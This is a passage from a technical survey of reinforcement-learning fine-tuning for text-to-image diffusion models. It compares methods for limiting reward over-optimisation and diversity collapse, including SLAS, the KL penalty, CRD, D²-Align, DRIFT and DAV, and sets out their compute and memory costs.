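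The theory of illusory advantages does not explain the benefit of win rates either. Four images with no ties always have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, however close their scores are, and normalising these gives the same advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 as before. Win rates do limit the influence of outliers. With scores of 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.600, ordinary normalisation gives the last image an advantage of 1.73 and the others between −0.60 and −0.55. Win rates lower the top advantage to 1.34 but spread the other three much further apart, even though their scores are almost identical. If converting scores to win rates prevents hacking, it may be because the images with the most extreme scores are often the hacked ones.

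Pref-GRPO seems to tolerate an imperfect judge. When Wang and colleagues reversed a random 10% of the judge's decisions, the UniGenBench score fell only from 69.5 to 67.9. But random reversals are a mild test because they do not favour any particular flaw in the images.

### Super-linear advantage shaping

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, deal with small differences more directly. Their method, SLAS, no longer divides by the standard deviation of each group. If Δr is an image's reward minus the group mean, the new advantage is

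A = sign(Δr) · |Δr|^(1+γ),

with γ above zero. SLAS then divides all the advantages in the batch by one common standard deviation, which keeps the size of the updates stable without making every group equal.

With γ = 1, for instance, the bakery images get −0.09, −0.01, 0.01 and 0.09 before this last division. Image D now counts nine times as much as image C, up from three times. The best image in the group with scores from 0.500 to 0.503 gets 0.00000225, which is 1/40,000 of image D's value, so that group has almost no influence.

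Sun and colleagues compared SLAS with their own run of DanceGRPO, using HPSv2.1 and CLIP as rewards for both. UniGenBench++ is a later version of Wang and colleagues' benchmark and also uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge.

| FLUX.1-dev | GenEval | UniGenBench++, short prompts | UniGenBench++, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.66 | 61.1 | 69.2 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.54 | 60.6 | 65.7 |
| SLAS | 0.67 | 62.6 | 68.3 |

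SLAS avoided most of the damage, but it barely improved on the original model and was slightly worse than that model on long prompts. Sun and colleagues suspect that the decline on long prompts came from training mostly on short ones. On short prompts, SLAS's text-rendering score fell from 37.6 to 28.2, the same drop as DanceGRPO's.

The DanceGRPO run is also an unusually weak baseline. In the DanceGRPO paper, training FLUX on the same pair of rewards raised its GenEval score. That training used a curated private set of prompts, whereas Sun and colleagues used a public set. The choice of prompts may therefore affect reward hacking as much as the advantage formula does.

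SLAS assumes that a large gap in reward is reliable and amplifies it, while win rates assume the opposite and ignore the gap's size. SLAS should work well when the scorer's errors are small and common, but it could make reward hacking worse when the scorer badly overrates a few hacked images. Nobody has yet compared the two methods under the same reward.

### The KL penalty and GRPO-Guard

The KL penalty is the oldest and best-documented defence against reward hacking. Liu and colleagues trained Flow-GRPO with and without it, and Zhu and colleagues reproduce the scores. Training on GenEval reached a GenEval score of 0.95 in both cases. Without the penalty, ImageReward fell from the original model's 0.87 to 0.44 and PickScore from 22.34 to 21.16. With the penalty, ImageReward rose to 1.03 and PickScore to 22.37. In training on OCR accuracy, adding the penalty lowered accuracy from 0.93 to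 0.92 but raised ImageReward from 0.58 to 0.95.

This protection has so little downside because of the form of the reward-tilted distribution. Two images with the same reward get the same factor exp(r/β), so their relative odds are the same as in the reference model. If a beautiful bakery and an ugly one both pass the text check, the optimal model still generates the beautiful one more often, by the same ratio as the reference model. Without the penalty, the objective doesn't distinguish between them.

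The KL penalty is a good defence against blind spots in the reward but only a partial one against biases. If a biased reward gives a flawed image an extra 0.1, then at β = 0.05 the optimum multiplies that image's relative odds by e², or about 7. A larger β reduces this effect, but it also reduces the real gains. The weaker protection against biases might also be why Xue and colleagues saw little difference without the penalty in DanceGRPO, where preference models supplied most of the rewards.

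Flow-GRPO also clips probability ratios to restrain training, but the upper limit rarely takes effect. The algorithm averages the log-probability of a step over all D coordinates of the latent. Suppose an update shifts the predicted mean by m standard deviations in every coordinate, in directions unrelated to the random draws. The averaged log-ratio is then −m²/2, plus a random part of typical size m/√D. With 65,536 coordinates and m = 0.03, this is −0.00045 ± 0.00012. Almost every ratio is therefore below 1, under the upper limit of 1 + κ, so training can keep raising the probabilities of images with positive advantages.

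GRPO-Guard (Jing Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this kind of over-optimisation. According to Sun and colleagues, it normalises the ratios and reweights the gradients to regulate the clipping. Better clipping should slow reward hacking, but it also holds back real improvements.

### Does forward-process RL hack sooner?

Forward-process methods reach high rewards in fewer GPU hours, so they might also reach the harmful part of a run sooner. Zhu and colleagues argue that they are especially vulnerable because each round uses the latest model as its reference. If each round tilts that model by exp(r/β), then n rounds tilt the original by exp(n·r/β). In the bakery example, one round with β = 1 raises image D's probability only from 25% to 33%. Twenty such rounds raise it to 98%, the same as one round with β = 0.05, which imposes almost no penalty.

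Zhu and colleagues trained several methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with one reward at a time and tested them on prompts from DrawBench, a separate set. The Flow-GRPO scores come from its developers. The first row is from Zheng and colleagues' DiffusionNFT experiments, which gave the original model with guidance almost the same scores, so the rows should be comparable. CRD is Zhu and colleagues' own method.

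| Model | GenEval run: GenEval | ImageReward | PickScore | OCR run: OCR | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no CFG | 0.24 | −0.58 | 20.51 | 0.12 | −0.58 | 20.51 |
| Original, with CFG | 0.63 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| Flow-GRPO with KL penalty | 0.95 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 22.44 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.92 | 0.63 | 22.07 | 0.97 | −0.81 | 20.53 |
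| AWM, no CFG | 0.91 | 0.39 | 21.76 | 0.97 | −0.64 | 20.82 |
| AWM, with CFG | 0.86 | 1.06 | 22.12 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 22.36 |
| CRD | 0.93 | 0.98 | 22.48 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 22.40 |

After training on OCR accuracy without CFG, DiffusionNFT and AWM have ImageReward and PickScore values close to those of their starting point, the original model without CFG. Much of what looks like severe reward hacking is therefore poor image quality that the starting model already had and that the OCR reward provided no incentive to improve. AWM with CFG matches Flow-GRPO's ImageReward after OCR training and has higher OCR accuracy, though Zhu and colleagues found its images oversaturated and stylised.

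These scores also make DiffusionNFT and AWM look better than later checkpoints would, because Zhu and colleagues report early checkpoints for both, before hacking became more severe. Forward-process RL therefore probably does hack sooner in elapsed time if nothing limits it. But the table does not show that it loses more quality than group-based RL for the same gain in reward, since the two also differ in guidance and penalties.

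### Centered Reward Distillation

Centered Reward Distillation (CRD) is a forward-process method with a stronger anchor. Like DPO, it treats a reward as a log-ratio of probabilities plus an unknown constant that depends on the prompt. DPO cancels this constant by comparing two images, whereas CRD cancels it by subtracting the group average, which lets CRD use numerical rewards and whole groups of images.

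For each image, CRD estimates the reward implied by the model's change in denoising error,

R̂_i = −β · E[ ‖v_θ − v‖² − ‖v_old − v‖² ],

where v_old is the velocity of a slowly moving reference. The loss is the average over the group of

[ (r_i − mean r) − (R̂_i − mean R̂) ]².

The means can be ordinary averages or give more weight to high-reward images. Once the implied rewards differ by as much as the real ones, the loss is zero and no longer changes the model. However, adding the same amount to every R̂_i leaves the loss unchanged, so the model could get worse at denoising all the images in a group without any penalty. Diffusion-DPO has the same weakness.

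To guard against this, CRD adds a second loss that pulls the model towards the original network's velocity with CFG, which is a much better anchor than the unguided velocity. The pull is proportional to the image's raw reward on a scale from 0 to 1, so it is zero for an image that fails the check completely and strongest for a perfect one. CRD also uses one moving average of the model to generate images and a slower one as v_old. When Zhu and colleagues let v_old follow the model quickly, the reward rose faster but the images collapsed into the plain lettering described above.

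In the table, CRD keeps far more image quality than DiffusionNFT after OCR training, but its accuracy is five points lower. It roughly matches Flow-GRPO with the KL penalty and trains faster. The quality gap over DiffusionNFT is hard to attribute to the centred loss, because the CFG anchor alone would teach the model to imitate guided images. A DiffusionNFT run with the same anchor would separate the two effects.

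### How much human judges have confirmed

The scores for ArtifactReward, Pref-GRPO, SLAS, CRD and the KL penalty all come from automatic judges. In the Pref-GRPO study, people checked the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not the models. Five annotators judged, in 400 cases, whether an image met a specific requirement. Gemini agreed with their majority 83% of the time, compared with 92% agreement among the annotators. Gemini is therefore accurate enough to detect large differences in prompt-following, but the requirements do not cover oversaturation or a dark cast, the flaws that led Wang and colleagues to design Pref-GRPO.

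The most relevant human evidence comes from Arena, where FLUX.2-dev's rating from human votes rose after Ban and colleagues trained it with fast forward-process RL on preference and rubric rewards. The votes show that this method can improve a strong generator when its rewards cover more than preference.

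## Loss of diversity in each family

Alignment can narrow the range of images a model produces even when every image is good. Variety can be lost within a prompt, when the model draws nearly the same picture each time, or across prompts, when it gives the same face, lighting or style to pictures that should differ. For example, a model might vary the layout of a bakery from image to image but light every bakery, portrait and landscape like an advertisement.

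### Measures of variety

| Measure | What it computes | Images compared |
|---|---|---|
| DreamSim diversity | Mean squared distance between features tuned to human judgements of similarity | Same prompt |
| CLIP diversity | The same, with CLIP features | Same prompt |
| LPIPS-P | Mean perceptual distance | Same prompt |
| Spatial Dispersion Index (SDI) | One minus the average overlap of object positions | Same prompt |
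| LPIPS-A | Mean perceptual distance | All prompts |
| Identity Divergence Score (IDS) | Mean similarity of faces, so lower means more variety | All prompts |
| Artistic Style Coverage (ASC) | Range of painting styles reached, relative to real paintings | All prompts |
| Photographic Variance Score (PVS) | Spread of saturation, brightness and contrast | All prompts |
| Recall | Share of the original model's images that have a close match | All prompts |
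| Vendi score | Effective number of distinct images | All prompts |

A diversity measure that pools images from all prompts combines variety within prompts and variety between them. For squared distances, the total spread is the average spread within prompts plus the spread of the prompts' average images. The pooled measure can therefore stay high even when the model always generates the same image for a given prompt, because images for different prompts still differ.

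### Narrowing with a perfect reward

Suppose the reference model answers a bakery prompt with day scenes and night scenes equally often. Day scenes have a reward of 1.0 and night scenes 0.9, and both rewards are correct. At β = 0.1, the optimal reward-tilted distribution gives 73% day scenes and 27% night scenes. At β = 0.01, it gives over 99.99% day scenes, even though a reward gap of 0.1 means, under the Bradley–Terry model, that only 52.5% of people would choose the day scene over the night scene.

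The example also separates three causes of lost diversity. At β = 0.1, the trade-off between reward and KL penalty lowers the share of night scenes from 50% to 27%. If a biased reward model overrates day scenes by another 0.1, the optimum contains 12% night scenes. If the trained model then produces 1%, the optimiser caused the drop from 12% to 1%. Nobody can compute the tilted distribution for a real generator, so experiments have to separate these causes indirectly, for example by changing the reward while keeping the training method fixed.

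### Changing the penalty in preference optimisation

*Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences Through f-Divergence Minimization*, by Sun, Xia and colleagues, changes the trade-off by replacing the KL penalty with a general f-divergence. An f-divergence is the average of f(p/p_ref) over the reference model's images, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the usual KL(p ‖ p_ref), and f(u) = −log u gives KL(p_ref ‖ p). The Jensen–Shannon divergence, another option, compares each model with the average of the two.

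The optimum now satisfies r = β · f′(p/p_ref) + constant, where f′ is the derivative of f. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry model gives a DPO loss for each divergence,

L = −log σ( β f′(u_w) − β f′(u_l) ),

where u_w and u_l are the ratios p/p_ref for the winner and the loser. DMPO changed how the loss measures the gap between the model and its target, whereas this changes the target. Solving for the optimum in the bakery example gives these shares of day and night scenes:

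| Penalty | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| KL(p ‖ p_ref) | 73% / 27% | 99.995% / 0.005% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 85% / 15% | 99.998% / 0.002% |
| KL(p_ref ‖ p) | 71% / 29% | 95% / 5% |

The swapped KL protects night scenes best at small β because it becomes infinite if they disappear. However, training with it may mostly suppress rejected images instead of making preferred ones more likely. When the winner's probability has doubled and the loser's has halved, the loss is 16 times as sensitive to the loser's ratio as to the winner's, compared with 8 times for Jensen–Shannon and 4 times for the usual penalty.

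Sun, Xia and colleagues tested the penalties by modifying SPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They found that Jensen–Shannon gave the best trade-off between prompt match, preference scores and diversity, as well as the best results on human preference. But for small departures from the reference, Jensen–Shannon is half as strong as either KL penalty at the same β. Doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 brings its split in the example to 72% and 28%, almost the same as the usual penalty gives at 0.1. A fair comparison therefore needs a separately tuned β for each divergence.

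### Preference mode collapse on FLUX.1-dev

*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies the loss of diversity caused by a biased reward. In the paper, "preference mode collapse" means that a model converges on a narrow, high-scoring look.

Their benchmark, DivGenBench, has 3,200 prompts, divided equally among faces, art styles, layouts and tones. The face prompts combine ages, ethnicities, genders and features, while the style prompts name 27 kinds of art. The layout prompts specify two to five objects, and the tone prompts specify properties such as dim light or muted colour.

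For faces, styles and tones, the benchmark mostly tests whether a model produces the variety that the prompts ask for, so a model that drew one fixed picture per prompt could still score well. Only SDI, the layout measure, compares images from the same prompt. It divides the overlap of matching objects by the larger object count, so two sandwiches in one image and four in the next count as variety even if the prompt asked for three.

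Chen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2.1, alone or with a CLIP score. D²-Align is their own method.

| Training reward | Method | IDS (lower is better) | ASC | SDI | PVS | HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.310 |
| HPSv2.1 | DanceGRPO | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.361 |
| | Flow-GRPO | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 | 0.367 |
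| | SRPO | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 | 0.296 |
| | D²-Align | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 | 0.343 |
| HPSv2.1 and CLIP | DanceGRPO | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.523 | 0.344 | 0.333 |
| | Flow-GRPO | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 | 0.343 |
| | SRPO | 0.306 | 0.198 | 0.559 | 0.402 | 0.310 |
| | D²-Align | 0.237 | 0.247 | 0.631 | 0.418 | 0.314 |

Flow-GRPO with HPSv2.1 as the only reward lost three quarters of the original model's style coverage and more than half of its tonal spread. Adding CLIP to the reward recovered much of this, which is good evidence that the reward was partly responsible. The comparison doesn't isolate the reward's effect, though, because the HPSv2.1 score also rose less with CLIP added.

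Human evaluators also noticed the collapse. Twenty evaluators chose the model that best produced the requested variety without repetition. For tone, they chose the original model 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%.

SRPO, a reward-backpropagation method, trained for 20 steps and ended below the original model's HPSv2.1 score, while the two group-based methods trained for 300 steps and ended far above it. The table therefore does not show that SRPO preserves diversity better than group-based RL at the same reward.

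### How D²-Align corrects the reward

HPSv2.1 scores an image by the cosine between its feature vector and the prompt's vector, e. D²-Align adds a learned direction b to the prompt's vector and subtracts it, normalises the two results to get e₊ and e₋, and replaces e with

e₋ + ω(e₊ − e₋), with ω = 1.5.

For a small b, this is roughly e + 2b. Training has two stages:

1. Keep the generator frozen and spend 3,000 steps adjusting b to raise the corrected score of the generator's own images.
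2. Keep b frozen and train the generator for 20 steps by backpropagating the corrected score, with the known-noise reconstruction that SRPO also uses.

Chen and colleagues interpret b as a correction for the reward model's biases, such as higher scores for smooth, glossy pictures. However, the first stage moves the prompt vectors towards images that the original generator already makes, without using any human judgement of those biases. The corrected reward may therefore act partly as a pull towards that generator.

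The correction also increased diversity in DanceGRPO, raising style coverage from 0.130 to 0.205 and tonal spread from 0.259 to 0.437. But HPSv2.1 fell from 0.361 to 0.319, close to the original 0.310. An earlier DanceGRPO checkpoint with the same HPSv2.1 score might also have kept much of its diversity. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the diversity gain comes from a better reward direction and how much from moving the model less.

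### DRIFT: the argument for collapse to a single point

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* that collapse is inherent in RL fine-tuning, even when the reward isn't flawed. As β approaches zero, the tilted distribution approaches a Dirac delta, with all its probability on the image with the highest reward.

They add that the optimiser makes the problem worse. The gradient is an average over images from the current model, so a kind of image that stops appearing gets no signal from either the reward or the KL penalty. In groups of 24 images, a kind with a probability of 1% appears in about 21% of groups, and a kind with a probability of 0.1% appears in only about 2%. A rare kind of image can therefore disappear even if the optimum includes it.

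The limit assumes that a single image has the highest reward and that the reference model can produce it. With a fixed positive β, the optimum keeps some variety, as the bakery example shows. Liu, Li and colleagues acknowledge these conditions and claim only to reduce collapse. Their argument applies most directly to runs without a KL penalty, such as DanceGRPO's default.

Dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation also pushes the model towards collapse, because it enlarges small reward differences that would barely affect the tilted distribution.

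### DRIFT's three changes to group-based RL

DRIFT changes which images the model trains on, the prompts it receives and the advantages:

- For each prompt, the model generates twice as many images as it needs and keeps the half that look most alike. These groups tend to have fewer extreme rewards.
- During training, the sampler adds noise to the prompt's features. The noise is strongest at t = 1 and disappears by t = 0.4, so it affects layout more than detail.
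- Each image gets a diversity bonus, which is its average squared DreamSim distance from the rest of the group. DRIFT limits the size of the bonus, normalises it separately and adds it to the usual advantage with a weight of 0.5 or 0.6.

Surprisingly, training on similar images helped preserve diversity in a test on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Training on eight selected images gave a DreamSim diversity of 0.58 and a normalised PickScore reward of 0.73, compared with 0.47 and 0.54 for training on all 16 candidates. In a separate ablation that tested the three changes individually, the bonus raised DreamSim diversity by 50%, selection by 24% and prompt noise by 9%.

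The bonus can change which model is optimal, although Liu, Li and colleagues present a proof that it does not. They write the bonus as the difference in diversity between consecutive denoising steps, so most of the terms cancel along the path and leave the diversity of the finished image. That term can change how images rank. With a weight of 0.5, an image with reward 0.8 and diversity 0.5 beats one with reward 0.9 and diversity 0.2, by 1.05 to 1.00. The standard theorem requires the remaining term to be zero, so it does not apply. The bonus may still be useful, because it can protect variety by changing the ranking.

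### Gains at matched reward and diversity

The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on PickScore, with rewards rescaled to between 0 and 1. GARDO and DiverseGRPO are other diversity-preserving versions of GRPO, and Nabla-GFlowNet uses reward gradients.

| Method | DreamSim diversity | Recall | Vendi score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.647 | 1.000 | 72.7 | 0.17 |
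| GRPO | 0.376 | 0.069 | 36.2 | 0.74 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.401 | 0.083 | 39.1 | 0.74 |
| Nabla-GFlowNet | 0.397 | 0.090 | 38.9 | 0.71 |
| GARDO | 0.444 | 0.139 | 43.1 | 0.85 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.440 | 0.127 | 42.6 | 0.86 |
| DRIFT | 0.469 | 0.172 | 44.0 | 0.91 |

Liu, Li and colleagues report that, across two generators and two rewards, DRIFT gives 3.88% to 81.42% more diversity at matched reward and 14.38% to 56.45% more reward at matched diversity, averaged over the competing training methods. To match reward, they choose a DRIFT checkpoint that scores slightly above the baseline, and they match DreamSim diversity the same way. DRIFT's reward of 0.91 matches none of the baselines, so its row in the table probably combines different checkpoints, and one model may not achieve every number in it.

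The 81% gain is in recall on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where every trained model scores poorly. DRIFT's recall of 0.172 is well above GRPO's 0.069, but most of the original model's images still have no close match. DreamSim is a biased test because DRIFT trains on it. CLIP diversity is not fully independent either, because DreamSim uses CLIP features. The Vendi score is a more independent measure, and its average gain in this setting was 10.6%.

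The KL baseline is also weak, with a β of 0.001, a tenth of the value Flow-GRPO used for PickScore. DRIFT clearly improves on GRPO trained with little or no KL penalty, but the comparison doesn't show how much diversity a stronger penalty would have preserved.

### DAV and the evidence on reward backpropagation

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, try to preserve diversity by separating the search for high-reward images from the training of the model. Their method, DAV, alternates between the two. At each denoising step, the search draws several candidates, estimates the reward each will lead to, and randomly picks which to continue from, favouring those with higher estimates. If the reward is differentiable, its gradient also guides the candidates. The model then learns to reproduce the denoising paths that the search found.

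DAV's learning step minimises KL(target ‖ model), while KL-penalised RL minimises KL(model ‖ target). Suppose the target has 73% day scenes and 27% night scenes, and the model's share of night scenes falls from 1% to 0.01%. RL's divergence rises only from 0.27 to 0.31, while DAV's rises from 0.67 to 1.90, so DAV penalises the loss of night scenes much more. Both divergences have the same optimum if the model can match the target exactly, so the difference matters during training and when an exact match isn't possible.

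DAV's outputs can still become less diverse over time because each new search starts from the latest model and shifts it further toward high reward. The DAV-KL variant adds a penalty for moving away from the original model. Lee, Kim and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 40 animal prompts with an aesthetic reward and averaged the results over three random seeds.

| Method | Aesthetic reward | LPIPS-A | ImageReward |
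|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| TDPO | 6.78 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV-KL | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |
| DAS, search without training | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 |

DAS searches for good images at sampling time without changing the model's weights. It reached the same aesthetic reward as DRaFT with no loss of measured diversity, so that reward level did not require a narrower range of images. Much of DRaFT's loss of diversity in this comparison therefore seems to come from the way it optimises. Adjoint Matching also produced more diverse images than DRaFT-1, which supports the same conclusion.

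DDPO and DRaFT lost similar amounts of diversity, so this experiment doesn't suggest that reward backpropagation always reduces diversity more than policy gradients do. LPIPS-A pools all 40 prompts, but DAV also kept more variety than DDPO and DRaFT within individual prompts. Reward weighting again did poorly, failing to raise the aesthetic score when it replaced DAV's search.

Rohit Jena and colleagues also studied the trade-off between reward and diversity in a 2025 paper, and proposed annealed importance guidance, which changes how a trained model samples images. Liu, Li and colleagues object that such methods rely on hand-tuned sampling rules and do not prevent collapse during training.

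### Forward-process RL

None of these experiments measures diversity for DiffusionNFT or AWM. DiffusionNFT may lose diversity over repeated rounds, because its loss has no fixed reference model to keep the output from narrowing. AWM can use the original model as a fixed reference, which should slow the narrowing, but its fastest published runs used a moving average instead.

The closest evidence from a large model comes from Qwen-Image-2.0. During an unguided training run, apparently with a DiffusionNFT-style update, the model lost styles and well-known people that it could previously generate. This suggests a loss of variety across prompts, but its developers gave no diversity scores.

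## Compute, memory and data requirements

The budget usually determines how long a model trains, which affects how far the reward rises and how diverse its images remain. The four families need different amounts of computation per update and different data before training can start.

### Counting one update

A network evaluation is one pass of the generator over one noisy image. A standard round of DiffusionNFT draws 24 images for each of 48 prompts, or 1,152 in total. With ten sampling steps, generating them takes 11,520 evaluations. Classifier-free guidance (CFG) would double the count to 23,040.

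Training adds a backward pass to each model evaluation used to update the weights. A backward pass typically takes about as long as two forward evaluations, so each evaluation with a backward pass counts as three in the table. Every row assumes 1,152 images and no CFG. The comparison model is the reference model in Flow-GRPO and Diffusion-DPO, and the sampling model in DiffusionNFT.

| Method | Sampling evaluations | Trained evaluations | Comparison-model evaluations | Rough total |
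|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO, all ten stored steps | 11,520 | 11,520 | 11,520 | 57,600 |
| DiffusionNFT, ten noisy copies per image | 11,520 | 11,520 | 11,520 | 57,600 |
| DiffusionNFT, four noisy copies per image | 11,520 | 4,608 | 4,608 | 29,952 |
| Backpropagation through all ten steps, with checkpointing | 11,520 | 11,520 | 0 | 46,080 |
| DRaFT-1 | 10,368 | 1,152 | 0 | 13,824 |
| Diffusion-DPO, 576 stored pairs | 0 | 1,152 | 1,152 | 4,608 |

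Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT use the same amount of compute per round here, because Zheng and colleagues add noise to each image at the same ten timesteps that the sampler visited. DiffusionNFT is therefore faster because it needs fewer rounds and leaves out CFG. Using CFG in both sampling and training doubles every count in the Flow-GRPO row.

Training on fewer noisy copies of each image takes less compute per round. *FP4 Explore, BF16 Train* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the DiffusionNFT loss with four copies per image on FLUX.1-dev and six on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Using four copies cuts the rough compute total almost in half. Group-based RL can also train on only some of the denoising steps. DanceGRPO uses a random 60% of them.

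Li and colleagues report that, on their three models, training on one noisy copy took about as long as three to five sampling evaluations. This is consistent with the table's assumption of four evaluations (three for the model being trained and one for the comparison model).

Diffusion-DPO uses by far the least compute per image because it trains without sampling. Reward backpropagation can get an update direction from a single image, so it doesn't need groups and its updates can use far fewer than 1,152 images. But its backward pass also goes through the decoder and the reward model, and the table leaves out that compute.

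The compute needed for scoring depends on the judge. PickScore needs one pass of a fairly small network per image, or 1,152 per round. The rubric for FLUX.2-dev had about 18 questions per prompt, or almost 21,000 answers from a vision-language model per round. Pref-GRPO compares every pair of images in a group, so with 24 images per prompt it would need 276 comparisons per prompt and 13,248 per round. Scoring with a rubric or pairwise comparisons may take longer than sampling.

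### Memory

Reward backpropagation has the most difficult memory problem. Prabhudesai and colleagues give these figures for Stable Diffusion with one image at a time:

| Training method | GPU memory |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, one denoising step | About 20 GB |
| Backpropagation through 50 steps | About 1 TB |
| The same with LoRA | About 500 GB |
| The same with LoRA and gradient checkpointing | 15 GB |

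With checkpointing, memory hardly grows with the length of the chain, but Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate that each training step takes twice the processing.

The other three families train on one noisy image at a time, so their memory for intermediate results does not depend on the number of sampling steps. Flow-GRPO has to keep the noisy latents from every path, while DiffusionNFT keeps only the finished latents. This saves little memory for images, although Zheng and colleagues present it as an advantage. A latent of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at 512 × 512 pixels has 65,536 numbers, or 131 KB at 16 bits each. Ten steps produce 11 latents including the starting noise, so all 1,152 paths take about 1.7 GB, spread across the GPUs, compared with 0.15 GB for the finished latents alone. The difference matters more for video, where one latent covers many frames.

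Extra copies of the model can take much more memory. FLUX.1-dev has 12 billion parameters, so each full copy takes 24 GB at 16 bits per parameter. Training every weight with the usual Adam optimiser adds two running averages per weight, which take another 96 GB at 32 bits each. LoRA avoids most of this by training only small adapters, so the trained model, the reference and the sampling model can share one set of frozen weights. In AlignProp, the adapters have 800,000 parameters, compared with 800 million in the network. A large preference model can still cancel out the saving. The one for FLUX.2-dev has 27 billion parameters and takes 54 GB at 16 bits.

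A team with less memory can process a round in smaller batches and add up the gradients before updating the weights. Li and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on eight GPUs, each processing 12 images at a time, and accumulated gradients over 12 batches to reach 1,152 images. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, they could process only four images at a time on each GPU, so they used 36 batches. A single GPU with enough memory for the model could make the same update, but it would take roughly eight times as long.

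### Sampling in four bits

DanceGRPO's larger image pools made each update more effective, but most of the images were never used in training. Li and colleagues' method, Sol-RL, reduces the compute needed to generate the discarded images.

Image generators usually train in BF16, which uses 16 bits per number. FP4 uses four, enough for a sign and the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. In Nvidia's version, each block of 16 numbers shares a scaling factor, so the same few values can represent large or small numbers. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs can perform up to four times as many operations per second in FP4 as in BF16.

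Each round of Sol-RL has four stages:

1. An FP4 copy of the generator draws 96 candidates per prompt in six steps each, and the reward model scores them.
2. Sol-RL keeps the starting noise of the 12 best and 12 worst candidates.
3. The BF16 generator makes those 24 images again from the same starting noise, this time in ten steps.
4. The DiffusionNFT loss trains the generator on the new images, and Sol-RL converts the updated weights to FP4 for the next round.

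An ODE sampler's starting noise determines the image. FP4 rounding errors change details but mostly preserve the layout, so an image that scores well in FP4 usually scores well in BF16 too. Training on the FP4 images themselves was unstable and gave worse results. Forward-process RL uses its images as training targets, so the generator would learn to reproduce the rounding errors.

Li and colleagues also argue theoretically that the method gets safer as the pool of candidates grows, because the gap between the best and worst rewards widens while the largest possible rounding error stays fixed. But their bound on that error grows exponentially with the steepness of the velocity field, so it could be too loose to guarantee anything in practice. Their measurements provide better evidence, showing that FP4 and BF16 rankings agreed closely, especially for the best and worst images.

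On eight B200 GPUs, they compared Sol-RL with generating all 96 candidates in BF16. SANA is a smaller generator with 1.6 billion parameters.

| Model | Sampling, all BF16 | Sampling, Sol-RL | Whole round, all BF16 | Whole round, Sol-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 184 s | 79 s | 274 s | 169 s |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 451 s | 187 s | 691 s | 427 s |
| SANA | 65 s | 46 s | 95 s | 76 s |

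On FLUX.1-dev, sampling became 2.3 times as fast, but the whole round became only 1.6 times as fast because training still took 90 seconds. The speedup was smallest on SANA. After the same number of updates, HPSv2 scores were within about 1% of those from the all-BF16 version.

Increasing the pool from 24 to 96 candidates also raised the HPSv2 score from 0.357 to 0.369. Using fewer FP4 steps made the ranking less reliable, and the final score was 0.359 with two steps and 0.365 with four. Eight steps were no better than six.

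### Reusing old samples with OP-GRPO

Flow-GRPO discards its images after each round, even a rare success on a hard prompt. *OP-GRPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead stores the denoising path of the best image in a group, keeping at most one path per prompt. In later rounds, a minority of the prompts come from this store. For each of these prompts, the model generates one fewer image than usual, and the stored path completes the group.

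A stored path came from an older model, so the policy gradient needs a correction. Zhang and colleagues keep the clipped ratio p_θ/p_old at each step, where p_old is the current sampling model, and multiply the path's whole contribution by p_old(path)/p_stored(path), where p_stored is the model that made the path. If the current sampling model is 0.8 times as likely as the older one to produce the path, the path's contribution shrinks by a fifth. With this correction, clipping removed 11.8% of the reused samples from training. The alternative is to replace the ratio at each step with p_θ/p_stored, but clipping then limits the distance from a model that may be many rounds old, and it removed over 40% of the reused samples.

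The last denoising steps can dominate the whole ratio because their Gaussians are narrow. If the model's predicted mean has moved by 0.01 since it made the path, the log-probability typically changes by about 0.001 per coordinate when the standard deviation is 0.2, but by about 0.1 when it is 0.02. A few steps with changes that large would dominate the ratio, so OP-GRPO uses the stored path only up to a chosen step and lets the current model generate the rest. Training was unstable when either this cutoff or the path correction was removed.

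Zhang and colleagues report that OP-GRPO reached Flow-GRPO's final performance in 34.2% of the training steps on average. For text in videos, it needed 30.1% of the training time. The reduction comes almost entirely from needing fewer rounds rather than fewer images per round, since a group of 24 would still need 23 new ones.

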